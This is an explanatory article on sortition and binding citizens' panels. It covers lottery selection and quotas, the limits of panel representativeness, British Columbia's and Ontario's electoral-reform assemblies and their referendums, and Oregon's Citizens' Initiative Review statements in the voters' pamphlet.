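# How randomly selected panels' proposals can be made binding: referendums, required responses and chambers chosen by lot

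## What it means for a lottery panel's proposal to be binding

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery, as Athens did in the fifth century BC. Today it usually takes the form of a minipublic, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, which learns about a question, deliberates and reports. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic, often of 50 to 200 people, that meets over weeks or months and votes on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which is quicker, organisers survey a random sample, briefly inform its members and let them discuss the question, then survey them again. The result is the change in their opinions, and they don't write a joint text.

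In its explainer *Citizens' assemblies*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 89 assemblies and 231 smaller citizens' juries in a 2023 database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The average assembly had 85 members, met on nine days over 17 weeks, and cost about £758,000, though not every organiser reported a cost. The average jury had 46 members and cost about £84,000.

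Most randomly selected panels only advise. Setälä (2021) notes in *Advisory, Collaborative and Scrutinizing Roles of Deliberative Mini-Publics* that elected bodies rarely let them decide anything. A government can adopt a panel's report, pick out the parts it likes or ignore it. Reformers have tried several ways of giving these reports some force, and they tend to call all of them "binding", although they differ a lot.

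### From the invitation letter to the vote

Most people invited to join a randomly selected panel decline, so organisers can't simply draw names from a population register and seat whoever comes up. Instead, organisers mail a large number of random invitations, then hold a second lottery among those who volunteer, as Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) describe in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Typically 2 to 5% of the people contacted are willing. For Climate Assembly UK, a national panel held in 2020, the Sortition Foundation (a non-profit that runs such lotteries) wrote to 30,000 households, reaching about 60,000 eligible people. Of these, 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered for 110 seats.

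A pool like that rarely looks like the country. In this one, by the same paper's estimates, highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates than others. So the second lottery is usually a stratified selection, in which organisers set quotas, a minimum and a maximum for each trait, to make the panel match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must contain between 19 and 21 women. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers the easiest way to picture the draw, as picking 40 volunteers at random, discarding the whole panel if it misses any quota, and repeating until a panel passes. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the paper's software produces the same lottery faster.

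Quotas give volunteers from groups that seldom volunteer a much better chance of a seat than volunteers from overrepresented groups. An older, widely used algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance. In one pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, Flanigan and colleagues (2021) put the lowest chance any volunteer had under that algorithm at 0.03% or less, against an average of 6.4%. Their replacement algorithm raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Unequal chances matter more as panels gain power, because an equal chance to serve is one of the main arguments for giving power to panels chosen by lot.

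The panel then hears evidence from experts, advocates and interested groups, and questions them. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who don't work for the body that commissioned the panel. An advisory group with mixed views often checks the briefing materials for balance. Members then settle on recommendations, often by vote. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that several best-practice guides recommend a threshold of around 80%, which lets a little over a fifth of the members block a recommendation. The report goes to whoever asked for it, and for most panels the formal process ends about there.

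### Binding outcomes and binding procedures

A binding outcome is a decision that takes legal effect without anyone else's consent. A binding procedure is much weaker. It requires another body to vote on, answer or publish the panel's proposal, but leaves that body free to reject it. For example, a parliament required to debate forty recommendations by June fully complies if it debates them by then and rejects them all.

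When a panel's proposal is guaranteed a place on the ballot, the procedure is binding, but the voters make the decision. This is easy to confuse with a binding decision by the panel, because the result of a referendum is often binding too.

*Citizens' assemblies and direct democracy* (Stojanović, 2023) describes a climate council that the Swiss Greens proposed in September 2020, with 200 residents chosen by lot for six-year terms. If two thirds of the council backed a constitutional amendment, the text would go to parliament as though it were a citizens' initiative with the required 100,000 signatures. Government and parliament would then have to take a position or write a counterproposal. After that, the council could withdraw its text or insist on a popular vote, where the amendment would need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The council could therefore force a national vote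 but could not amend the constitution by itself. The National Council, the lower house, rejected the plan by 136 votes to 33 in December 2021.

Legal status also does not reliably predict whether a decision is carried out. Stojanović gives two examples. British politicians treated the referendum on leaving the European Union as final, although it was not legally binding. The Swiss parliament did not carry out the binding 2014 initiative "against mass immigration" because doing so would probably have ended Switzerland's agreements with the EU.

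### One parking rule and five final deciders

Suppose a city council convenes 60 residents to discuss traffic. After four weekends they propose a single rule that raises the price of a resident's permit to park in the centre from 40 to 200 euros a year and requires the city to spend the difference on buses. Forty-six members vote for it and 14 against.

If a panel only advises, councillors can let its proposal lapse without voting on it or giving a reason. They can also adopt only part of it, for example by approving the bus funding but dropping the permit price. Political scientists call this cherry-picking, and Setälä considers advisory panels especially prone to it. The ways of giving a proposal more force differ in who makes the final decision.

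Suppose the city charter sends the proposal to a referendum for ratification, which is the approval, by voters or in other systems by a second body, that turns a proposal into a rule. The voters can reject it, but it can also fail in other ways. The council can decline to call the vote if the charter gives it that choice, and if officials write the question, they can word it badly. If the charter demands a minimum turnout, the proposal can win the most votes and still fail. Even after a yes vote, city officials still have to change the price of the permits.

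When a proposal goes to an elected council, the useful device is a required response, which obliges the council to answer each recommendation by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has such a duty for recommendations from its permanent citizens' council. Under this duty, the parking rule would get a debate and an answer on the record, but it could still be voted down, or a committee could amend it from 200 euros to 60. Setälä nevertheless thinks parliamentary committees are the best place to send a panel's proposals, because their members are more used to deliberating across party lines. If a report is only sent to politicians individually, each of them is free to ignore it.

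An executive can promise in advance to comply with the panel. Suppose the mayor announces that the city will carry out any proposal that 80% of the panel supports. The parking rule would fail in the panel, because it needed 48 votes and got 46. Even if it had passed, the mayor might have discovered that only the council can set fees, or might have lost the next election to someone who had promised nothing. Unless a law backs it, the promise creates neither a binding outcome nor a binding procedure. It can still work, because breaking a public promise does a politician some political harm.

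In a mixed body, the city seats 20 councillors alongside 40 residents. The councillors hear the evidence on parking and may defend the rule afterwards. They may also argue the residents out of it, since they know the budget and are practised at arguing, and Setälä counts this kind of dominance among the main risks of mixing. If the mixed body makes the final decision, the rule fails only if the joint vote goes against it or a court intervenes. Otherwise, the proposal goes to the full council, most of whose members did not attend the four weekends.

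**The panel itself.** The panel's vote of 46 to 14 is enough, and the new price applies from January. Members could have voted the rule down, a court can strike it down if it conflicts with national law, and the council may be able to repeal it later if the charter allows. This is the only one of the five routes in which a panel of residents alone produces a binding outcome, and governments almost never choose it. One reason is that constitutions define the powers of elected representatives, and many don't let a parliament hand those powers over without an amendment. Other proposals would have a panel share power with elected representatives. Setälä describes proposals for second chambers chosen by lot, some with roughly the same powers as the elected chamber and others able only to delay its laws. A city chamber with only the power to delay could hold up a parking rule written by the council,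 but it could not enact its own.

### Panel size and who accepts

How well a vote of 46 out of 60 reflects the city's views depends on the panel's size and how its members came to serve on it, even if the margin looks decisive.

In the ideal case, simple random sampling, everyone has the same chance of an invitation and everyone accepts. If a share *p* of the population holds some view, the share in a sample of *n* people will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in about 95 samples out of 100. This margin is largest when opinion splits evenly (*p* = 0.5), where it equals 0.98/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many people. The last column below shows how often most of the panel would start out opposed to a rule that 55% of the population supports.

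| Panel size | 95% margin | Chance of a majority on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | 24% |
| 40 | ±15 points | 21% |
| 160 | ±8 points | 9% |
| 669 | ±4 points | 0.5% |

Most real panels are near the top of the table. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 40 participants in the OECD's data, and three quarters of the panels had fewer than 78. A random panel of 40 will nearly always have a majority for something that 70% of the population wants. But when the public is closely divided, a narrow majority on a panel of that size is poor evidence of what the public thought beforehand.

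No one can run the ideal case in practice. In the same data, the median acceptance rate is 4%, and nine in ten cases fall below 11%. Suppose the city in the parking example is split evenly between people who trust the council and people who don't, and that 6% of the first group accept the invitation but only 3% of the second. Two thirds of the pool will then trust the council. A panel of 669 drawn from that pool will closely match the two-thirds share, so it will overstate the city's trust in the council by about 17 points. Changing the panel's size does not reduce this error, and the formula does not account for it.

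Quotas fix this only for traits that organisers can measure in both the volunteers and the population. According to one study that Spada and Peixoto cite, people refuse for reasons that include doubting their own competence, avoiding public meetings, feeling alienated from politics and expecting the panel to change nothing. No register records these reasons, so organisers can't set quotas for them. Even with measurable traits, a panel soon has too few seats to cover every combination. It would need at least 1,250 people to include one for each combination of five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes.

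The 2020 paper by Flanigan and colleagues describes a partial correction for differences in who volunteers. The method uses an estimate of each volunteer's probability *q* of accepting an invitation and sets their chance of a seat roughly in proportion to 1/*q*. A volunteer from a group that accepts at 1% therefore gets about four times the chance of one from a group that accepts at 4%. Because the estimate rests on recorded traits, it can't correct for unrecorded ones such as shyness. An algorithm also can't seat people who aren't in the pool. A proportional Climate Assembly UK would have had 6.5 seats for people "not at all concerned" about climate change, but only four of its 1,715 volunteers were in that group.

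The margins of error also apply only to members' views when they arrive. After several weekends of talking, those views are no longer independent, and one persuasive member or one bad facilitator can sway the whole panel. Spada and Peixoto argue that organisers would need to run several parallel panels and average the results to estimate what the whole population would conclude after the same discussions, and they know of nobody who has done this.

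The public seems to care whether a panel is representative, at least when someone points it out. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, asked 1,308 people in Ireland to judge an invented decision on a universal basic income, which always went against the respondent's own view. When a representative panel had been involved, people rated the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result, by about 60% of a standard deviation. A skew of 5 percentage points, towards graduates or towards the other side of the argument, roughly halved that gain, and a skew of 20 points could wipe it out. Parliament took the final decision in every version, so Germann did not test a panel with authority of its own, which people might well judge more strictly.

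Governments can ignore a panel's advice, and often do. Escobar and Elstub (2026), in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, call the impact of minipublics uneven and dependent on political will. Making a panel's proposals binding would solve this problem, but it raises the question of who authorised the panel. Nobody elected its members or can vote them out, and a few dozen volunteers are an unreliable sample of the public. Much of the history of these panels since British Columbia's 2004 assembly, whose proposal went to a referendum, consists of attempts to give their proposals more force while also answering that question.

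## Canada, 2003–2009: assemblies whose proposals went to referendum

British Columbia promised a referendum on its assembly's proposal before the assembly had met. The province elected its legislature by first past the post, which gives each district to the candidate with the most votes. In 1996 the Liberals got more votes than the New Democratic Party but lost the election. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 57% of the vote. They had campaigned on a promise to let a panel chosen by lottery review the electoral system and to hold a province-wide referendum on any change it recommended.

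The new premier, Gordon Campbell, kept the promise even though his party had just won nearly every seat under the existing system. The legislature unanimously approved the assembly's terms of reference and the conditions for any referendum.

### How British Columbia's assembly worked

The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how the draw worked. The province's election office picked names at random from the voters list, balanced by age and sex, and the assembly's staff wrote to 23,034 people. Of these, 1,715 expressed interest, and 964 of them came to one of 27 meetings around the province. There, staff explained the work, put the names of everyone still willing and eligible into a hat, and drew one man and one woman for each riding. The 158 members chosen included nobody from the province's First Nations, so the government changed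 the terms to let staff draw two more people from among the Aboriginal volunteers, which brought the assembly to 161 members including the chair.

Only about 4% of the people who got a letter came to a meeting, so the members were unusually willing to give up a year of weekends.

The members could only consider how votes turn into seats. Their proposal had to fit the Canadian constitution and a parliamentary system, and they couldn't add seats to the legislature. For six weekends from January to March 2004 they heard lectures on electoral systems and discussed them in small groups. In May and June they held 50 public hearings, attended by about 3,000 people, and they received 1,603 written submissions. They deliberated over another six weekends in the autumn. Only one member resigned.

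Under Campbell's promise, the government had to put the assembly's own proposal on the ballot, and its members wrote the question. If the proposal passed, the government had to introduce a bill.

### Why the members chose the single transferable vote

Members wanted an electoral system that gave parties seats in proportion to their votes, kept representatives tied to local areas and offered voters more choice. By the autumn they had narrowed the options to two. Under mixed-member proportional (MMP), which Germany and New Zealand use, voters elect some representatives in ordinary ridings, and others are added from party lists to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters in a riding with several seats rank the candidates, and anyone who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat. Votes a winner doesn't need pass to those voters'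 next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes pass on in the same way. This continues until every seat is filled.

On 23 October 2004 the assembly chose STV over MMP by 123 votes to 31. The next day members voted 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post, and 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the province.

Ratner, who got permission to observe the discussion groups, describes their debate in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*. Members from the rural north worried about enormous ridings, and STV could partly address this by having two or three seats per riding there and up to seven in the cities. It also gave independent candidates a real chance. When a facilitator explained that independents would have almost none under MMP, some members in Ratner's group became less keen on MMP. Others disliked having two classes of members in the legislature.

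Most people who spoke at the hearings or wrote in had asked for MMP, although Ratner attributes some of this to an organised campaign by the Green Party. The members set this preference aside, partly because they now knew more than the members of the public advising them. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, finds this awkward for the assembly's claim to speak as ordinary citizens, since to him it resembles the everyday experience of a legislator or a city councillor at a public hearing.

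The staff may also have influenced the choice. Kenneth Carty, the political scientist who directed the assembly's research, gave members a list of eight desirable features, and almost all members picked the top three. He also suggested designing the STV model first. When members voted between the two systems, they had finished the STV model but not the MMP one, which the chair later admitted was a flaw. STV won by 92 votes, so a finished MMP model would probably still have lost.

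### The votes of 2005 and 2009

The province voted on 17 May 2005, alongside a general election. To pass, the proposal needed 60% of the vote overall and a majority in at least 60% of the ridings, or 48 of 79. It won a majority in 77 ridings but failed because it got only 57.7% of the overall vote.

The referendum's failure did not rule the reform out. When members worried about the threshold in 2004, Carty had told them that the government would have to introduce legislation if support reached 60% but could still choose to if it fell short. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) cites a June 2005 poll in which 47% said the proposal had failed, while 39% wanted the government to bring in STV anyway. That autumn the government announced a second vote on the same proposal, which it eventually held with the May 2009 election.

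This time the government gave each side $500,000 to campaign. The Yes side spent the money on the usual election work, such as lawn signs, volunteers and some television. The No side, run by a small group of experienced political operatives, paid for polling and focus groups first, then bought heavy television and radio advertising for the last three weeks. The government also had a map of the new ridings drawn up. The map probably helped the No side, because the size of the ridings became one of its main themes.

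The ballot wording changed too. In 2005 voters decided whether the province should "change to the BC-STV electoral system as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly". In 2009 they chose between "the existing electoral system" and an STV system that the assembly had merely "proposed". The existing system won by 61% to 39%, enough to pass both tests that STV had faced in 2005.

### Ontario and the Netherlands

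Ontario copied British Columbia's model in 2006, including the promise of a referendum and the double threshold. Its 103 citizens worked for eight months and took their final vote in April 2007, according to *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Rose 2007), written by their academic director. They recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), which 37% of voters supported in the October referendum.

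| Referendum | Proposal | Turnout | For change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, May 2005 | STV, from an assembly | 61% | 57.7% |
| Prince Edward Island, November 2005 | MMP, without an assembly | 33% | 36% |
| Ontario, October 2007 | MMP, from an assembly | 52% | 37% |
| British Columbia, May 2009 | STV, from the 2004 assembly | 55% | 39% |

French also notes that the two assemblies chose different systems, and doubts that a second British Columbia assembly would necessarily have picked STV. In theory, a panel's conclusion is what the public would have decided after the same learning and discussion, so another panel from the same province should agree with it. Ontario's choice can't show whether a second British Columbia panel would have agreed, because Ontario is a different province with different politics. Testing that would have required parallel panels of the kind Spada and Peixoto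 call for, and neither province ran any.

The Netherlands held an assembly on electoral reform in 2006, the Burgerforum, modelled on British Columbia's (Lang 2007, *But is it For Real?*). The Dutch government promised no referendum, so the members' proposal went to politicians who could drop it without asking voters, and no reform followed. A guaranteed referendum would at least have required a public decision. But French thinks the Dutch case reveals more about Dutch politics than about citizens' assemblies, and one case can't show whether Dutch voters would have accepted the proposal.

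### Whether voters trusted the assembly

Few voters had time to study vote-counting rules. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues asked in *Deliberation, information, and trust* (2009) whether voters could rely on the assembly's work instead. French reports that they found two kinds of supporter in the 2005 vote. The larger group, whom they called populists, needed to know that the members were ordinary people from all walks of life who had deliberated fairly and largely agreed. A smaller group needed to be sure that the randomly chosen members knew what they were doing.

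Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009), in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, compare this with a second survey from 2009. In 2005, people who knew about the assembly were "far more likely" to vote yes, especially if they knew that the government hadn't packed it with insiders. By 2009 that effect had almost disappeared. The article doesn't give the sample sizes, the share of voters who had heard of the assembly or how much knowing about it raised support, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Carty had also directed research for the assembly he was assessing.

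Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, build a theory on this kind of trust, using British Columbia as one example. In their account, a voter who relies on someone else's judgment has to decide whether that person is competent and wants the same things as the voter. A party may understand electoral systems very well and still favour whichever one wins it the most seats. A panel of ordinary citizens who have studied the question for a year is easier to trust on both counts.

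But voters have to know the panel exists. In Ontario, newspaper columnists attacked the assembly before it had any members, and then most of the media barely covered it. In a poll Pilon cites, taken halfway through the campaign, 47% of people knew nothing about the choices on the ballot and another 41% knew very little. Oregon later dealt with this problem more directly by printing a citizen panel's statement in the pamphlet every voter receives.

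### Explanations for the defeats

The threshold explains only British Columbia's 2005 defeat, where a simple majority would have been enough to pass the proposal. Prince Edward Island, Ontario and, in 2009, British Columbia all voted against change by more than 20 points.

Many people blamed weak publicity. The British Columbia government had spent $5.5 million on the assembly but set aside only $800,000 to publicise the 2005 referendum. In the last weeks of that campaign, the share of people who said they knew little or nothing about STV rose from 64% to 66%. The funding for both campaigns in 2009 was partly meant to fix this. Carty and colleagues found that awareness of the referendum rose from 56% to 66%, but voters scored only slightly better on a test about STV, averaging 2.5 right answers out of 6, and more than a third said they knew nothing about it. Since people knew so little in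 both years, ignorance can't explain why support fell by 19 points from 2005 to 2009.

Lack of information may explain many of the No votes. In a survey after the 2005 referendum, more than half of those who voted against STV said they did so because they didn't feel knowledgeable. *When Citizens Decide*, a 2011 book on the Canadian and Dutch assemblies by Fournier, van der Kolk, Carty, Blais and Rose, treats lack of information as a central cause of the defeats. According to French, their surveys found that the few well-informed voters liked the assemblies' proposals more than other voters did. The researchers then simulated a vote in which everyone was equally well informed, and the proposals did much better.

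French objects that people may have learned about the proposal because they already disliked the old system. If so, informing everyone else would sway them less than the simulation suggests. *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*, a study for the Institute for Research on Public Policy, concludes that MMP would probably have fallen short of 60% even after a more informative campaign, because concern for proportionality and fairness wasn't widespread enough. French's objection is a good one, and the simulated result is probably best read as an upper limit.

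Neither of British Columbia's main parties took an official position in 2005 or 2009, so party silence can't explain the fall in STV's support either. It may have helped STV in 2005, when Liberal voters had no guidance from their leaders and split about evenly. In 2009 only about one in five Liberal voters supported STV. Support among NDP and Green voters fell by less than 5 points and stayed above 60%. If Liberal voters made up about 46% of referendum voters, as they did of voters in the 2005 election, their 30-point swing accounts for roughly 14 of the 19 points that STV lost.

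Pilon thinks STV looked like insurance to many party supporters in 2005 because, after two strange elections, they weren't sure how their party would do under the old system. The 2005 election restored normal competition between the Liberals and the NDP, and Liberals again favoured the system that kept them in power. The surveys support this. By 2009 Liberal voters had become about 20 points more favourable to a party winning most of the seats without most of the votes. Carty and colleagues agree that the Liberals were decisive but give more weight to the assembly's fading influence. They estimate that these changes and smaller shifts in opinion together account for about two thirds of the drop, and they suspect that the new ballot wording contributed to the rest.

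The surveys fit badly with the No campaign's explanation that people turned against STV once they understood it. Among voters who didn't support the Liberals, those who knew more about STV liked it more, and among Liberals knowledge made no difference. Few people worried much about the complicated count. Pilon had suggested in his earlier book, *The Politics of Voting*, that MMP might have done better in British Columbia, but a reviewer was not convinced, and MMP had lost badly in the two provinces that voted on it.

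British Columbia voted again in 2018, without an assembly behind the proposals. Miljan reports in *Referendum Blues* that 61.3% chose first past the post, almost the same share as in 2009, on a turnout of 42%. The 2005 vote therefore looks like the exception, and it had both a popular assembly and an unusually unsettled party system behind it. Ontario's proposal also came from an assembly and lost, which suggests that an assembly alone doesn't explain the 2005 result. But few Ontarians were paying attention to their assembly, so its defeat doesn't show that trust in an assembly makes no difference. There have been too few referendums to separate the two causes cleanly.

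The assembly dissolved in December 2004, five months before the first vote, which probably made its proposal harder to pass. About two thirds of the members joined an alumni group to explain the proposal, but they had little money and no official role. Fournier and his co-authors think future assemblies should stay together and argue for their proposals during the campaign. French replies that this would attract a different sort of volunteer, and that a government could hardly justify paying for one side of a referendum. In 2009 British Columbia gave both sides equal grants, but the No side made better use of the money.

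### The case for and against the 60% rule

Many assembly members thought from the start that the threshold was unreachable. Ratner interviewed 53 of them a month after they disbanded, and at least half held this view or objected to other limits on their mandate. Pilon argues that the government had no good legal or historical precedent for the rule. The Liberals had won 77 seats in 2001 with 57% of the vote, and they won re-election with 46% on the same day that STV failed with slightly more than 57%. The political scientist David Moscrop later told Canadian parliamentarians that the threshold was arbitrary and that 50% was enough for Britain to leave the European Union (testimony on openparliament.ca).

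People also disagree about why the rule existed. Some scholars whom Pilon cites think Campbell needed it to get the plan past opponents in his own cabinet, and one calls it "process manipulation". Carty, Blais and Fournier don't think the government designed the process to fail.

There are good reasons to require a supermajority, whatever Campbell's motives were. Electoral rules decide who makes all the other laws, and a party with a brief, narrow majority could rewrite those rules in its own favour. A higher threshold makes this harder and forces reformers to find support beyond one camp. It also screens out majorities that won't last. If a simple majority had been enough in 2005, British Columbia would have been due to use STV for the first time in May 2009, the month 61% of its voters rejected it.

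The 2009 result isn't conclusive, since voters were judging a system they had never used, on a ballot with a different question from the one in 2005. The 60% rule also protects the existing system even when most voters choose to replace it. In 2005 first past the post survived with about 42% of the vote. The proposal failed narrowly that year. On a turnout of 61%, about 35% of registered voters voted Yes, and reaching the threshold would have taken about 37%.

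Reformers can protect electoral rules from narrow majorities in other ways. One is Switzerland's double majority of voters and cantons. STV would have passed an equivalent test in 2005, when it won majorities in 77 of 79 ridings. Ireland, which later put several assembly proposals to referendums, requires only a simple majority of votes cast. The British Columbia assembly had recommended that the province review STV, with citizens involved, after three elections. That review would have shown whether most voters still supported STV after using it, which a threshold applied beforehand can't show.

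## Oregon, 2010–2026: a citizen panel's statement in the voters' pamphlet

Before each general election, Oregon mails registered voters a pamphlet about the measures on the ballot. Starting in 2010, some editions included a page written by about two dozen voters, chosen by lottery, who had spent several days studying one of those measures. This process is called the Citizens' Initiative Review. British Columbia's assembly had struggled to reach voters, but many Oregon voters already read the pamphlet. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues report in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* that 80% of Oregon voters use it when deciding how to vote.

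An Oregon panel reviews an initiative, a proposed law or constitutional amendment that citizens have put on the ballot by collecting signatures. The panel doesn't write its own proposal, and it can't amend the initiative or take it off the ballot. Its only legal power is that the Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, has to print its statement in the voters' pamphlet. Voters make the binding decision and can ignore the statement.

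### How the review became law

The idea grew out of the citizens' jury, a method that the reformer Ned Crosby developed in the 1970s. John Gastil, a communication scholar, had discussed it with him for decades. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014), he recalls first proposing a score next to each candidate's name on the ballot, showing how often the candidate had voted the same way as randomly chosen panels. Having panels review ballot measures appealed more to state legislators, who often feel that initiatives limit their control over budgets and laws.

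Washington state didn't adopt the plan. In Oregon, two activists founded a non-profit called Healthy Democracy Oregon and ran an unofficial trial in 2008. The legislature then authorised an official trial for the 2010 election, which the non-profit also ran. In 2011 the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* made the review permanent and set up an 11-member commission to oversee it, with four seats reserved for former panellists. *Enrolled Senate Bill 1544* later gave them six seats, a majority.

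The 2010 panels reviewed Measure 73, on longer prison sentences, and Measure 74, on medical marijuana. In 2012 they reviewed Measure 85, which directed corporate tax refunds to schools, and Measure 82, on private casinos. The measures that later panels reviewed included one on labels for genetically modified food and another on corporate tax.

### How a review works

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* sets out the current rules. The commission picks a measure, considering its cost, whether it would amend the state constitution and whether there is money for a review. It then draws 18 to 24 voters from a random sample, matching the electorate as closely as it can on place of residence, party, voting history and age, in that order of priority. Panellists receive daily pay and travel expenses.

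The 2011 law had panels meet for five days in a row. Panels must now meet for at least three days and do at least 24 hours of work. A measure's sponsors choose two people to argue for it, the commission chooses two to argue against it, and both sides normally get equal time. In 2012, panels spent Monday learning about the process and the measure, and on Tuesday they heard from both sides. On Wednesday they questioned witnesses they had picked from a list. On Thursday they heard a last round of argument from both sides and then drafted their findings. On Friday they wrote up the case for and against the measure.

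The advocates can comment on the drafts before the panel files them, but the panel decides what to change. Each part of the statement can be up to 250 words long. The state prints a notice beside the statement explaining that the opinions are the panellists' and that the state does not endorse them.

The format has changed since 2010. The first statements had key findings, arguments for and against, and a section of "shared agreement". The Measure 73 panel wanted to use the last section to warn voters that the measure combined two unrelated subjects, sex crimes and drunk driving. The organisers refused because the 2009 law required the section to be neutral, and the panellists wrote about the review process instead. The 2011 law replaced the section with "additional policy considerations", which need the support of three quarters of the panel.

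Early statements also showed how the panel had split. The 2012 page on casinos labelled the case against the measure "position taken by 17 of 24 panelists". Current law lets a panel publish how many members agreed with the key findings, but doesn't require it to report how they would vote on the measure. If members are unanimous, the panel can print "No panelist took this position" in place of the other side's argument, so readers could still work out the result. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the statement as key findings and the strongest accurate arguments on each side, and doesn't mention a vote. Including the vote matters because readers can copy it without reading anything else.

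### The Measure 73 study

Measure 73 raised the minimum sentence for certain repeat sex crimes to 25 years and required jail time for repeat drunk drivers. A September phone survey put support at 67 to 73% (Gastil, 2017, *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making*), but the panel opposed the measure 21 to 3. Members had learned, for instance, that it could mean long prison terms for teenagers who exchanged sexual messages with underage peers more than once.

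Gastil's team ran an online experiment in the last weeks of the campaign to test whether the panel's page could change votes. The 431 participants were Oregonians who hadn't yet voted or read the pamphlet. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups and then asked how they planned to vote.

| What the group read | Would vote yes | Would vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 31% |
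| A letter introducing the pamphlet | 66% | 34% |
| The official summary and cost estimate | 66% | 34% |
| The panel's statement | 40% | 60% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 108 people, and the 26-point gap between the bottom two rows has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The statement clearly influenced people, but the experiment was too small to measure the size of the effect precisely.

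Many participants had answered the same question in August, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds. Among those who had supported the measure, 71% still did after reading the statement, compared with 88% in the other groups. Undecided participants shifted the most. Of those who read the statement, 78% ended up against the measure, while those in the other groups split almost evenly, with 53% in favour. Few opponents changed their minds in any group.

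The team also ran a phone survey, calling at least 200 new people in each of the campaign's last nine weeks. People who had read the statement were more likely to oppose the measure, and Gastil calls this association as strong as the experimental result. But these people had chosen to read it and may already have differed from other voters. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018), the journal article on both studies, describes the phone results as partly "mixed". The experiment is stronger evidence that reading the statement changed people's voting intentions.

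Voters passed Measure 73 anyway, with 57%. This was well below its September support, but the campaign against it may have caused some of the drop. Gastil doesn't estimate how many votes the measure lost because of the panel, since nobody knows exactly how many people read the panel's statement.

### What readers learn

In 2012 the researchers tested 400 voters' knowledge of Measure 85, again in four groups. One group read the panel's statement, another the official explanatory and financial statements, another the arguments that campaigners pay to print in the pamphlet, and the last read nothing. Those who read the panel's statement scored highest and were also more confident in their correct answers. They got twice as many answers right as those who read nothing, but still only about four out of ten.

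A much larger 2023 study by Gastil and colleagues combines experiments on 13 reviews held from 2010 to 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. In these experiments, 10,872 voters judged factual claims about their measure, giving 67,120 answers on 82 claims. The researchers scored each answer from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right).

Reading the statement raised scores for 12 of the 13 measures. The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers report that correct answers rose from 44% to about 60%, but also that they rose by about 10 points, which would bring them only to about 54%. The lower figure is safer to use.

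The researchers had enough data to test 69 claims separately. Readers did significantly better on 33 of them and significantly worse on three, with no clear difference on the rest. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

Comparing the panel's statement with the official guide is a tougher test than comparing it with no guide. In the six reviews that allowed this test, people who read only the panel's page got 50% of answers right, against 44% for people who read only the official guide. In a partly different set of five reviews, adding the panel's page to the official guide raised correct answers from 49% to about 60%. This second comparison is closer to what voters face, because a pamphlet with the panel's page also includes the official material.

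Democrats and Republicans learned about equally, which is encouraging because partisans might have rejected facts that hurt their side. People who believed ordinary citizens can solve problems by talking them through learned somewhat more than others.

### Learning, changing a vote and copying the panel

There is good evidence that people learn facts from the panel's statement, at least when researchers ask them to read it shortly before an election. The evidence that reading it changes votes is much weaker and comes mostly from Measure 73, where undecided voters and some supporters turned against a popular measure after reading strong criticism of it. The 2012 experiment showed a gain in knowledge, but Gastil cautions that it can't show a direct effect on voting.

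Nobody has properly tested whether readers simply copy the panel. The Measure 73 statement gave readers the panel's arguments and its vote on the same page, and no group saw one without the other. Some readers may have found the arguments convincing, while others may only have noticed that 21 of 24 people like them opposed the measure. A better experiment would give one group the full page and another the same page without the vote.

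Measure 74 provides some evidence that voters don't simply copy the panel's vote. The panel supported the medical marijuana plan by 13 votes to 11, but Gastil and Knobloch found in their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* on the 2010 reviews that people who read the statement became less inclined to support the measure. The panel's first key finding was that the text was unclear on regulation and enforcement, and readers may have paid more attention to that than to the vote. This evidence is weak, though, because such a close vote gave readers little to copy.

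Measure 73 is the only measure for which the 2023 study found no gain in knowledge, although the team's 2018 article reports that the panel's statement on it did affect what readers knew. Different ways of scoring the answers might explain the conflict. If the 2023 result is right, the largest known change in votes happened without readers getting better at the factual questions. Arguments those questions didn't cover, or the panel's vote, could still have persuaded them.

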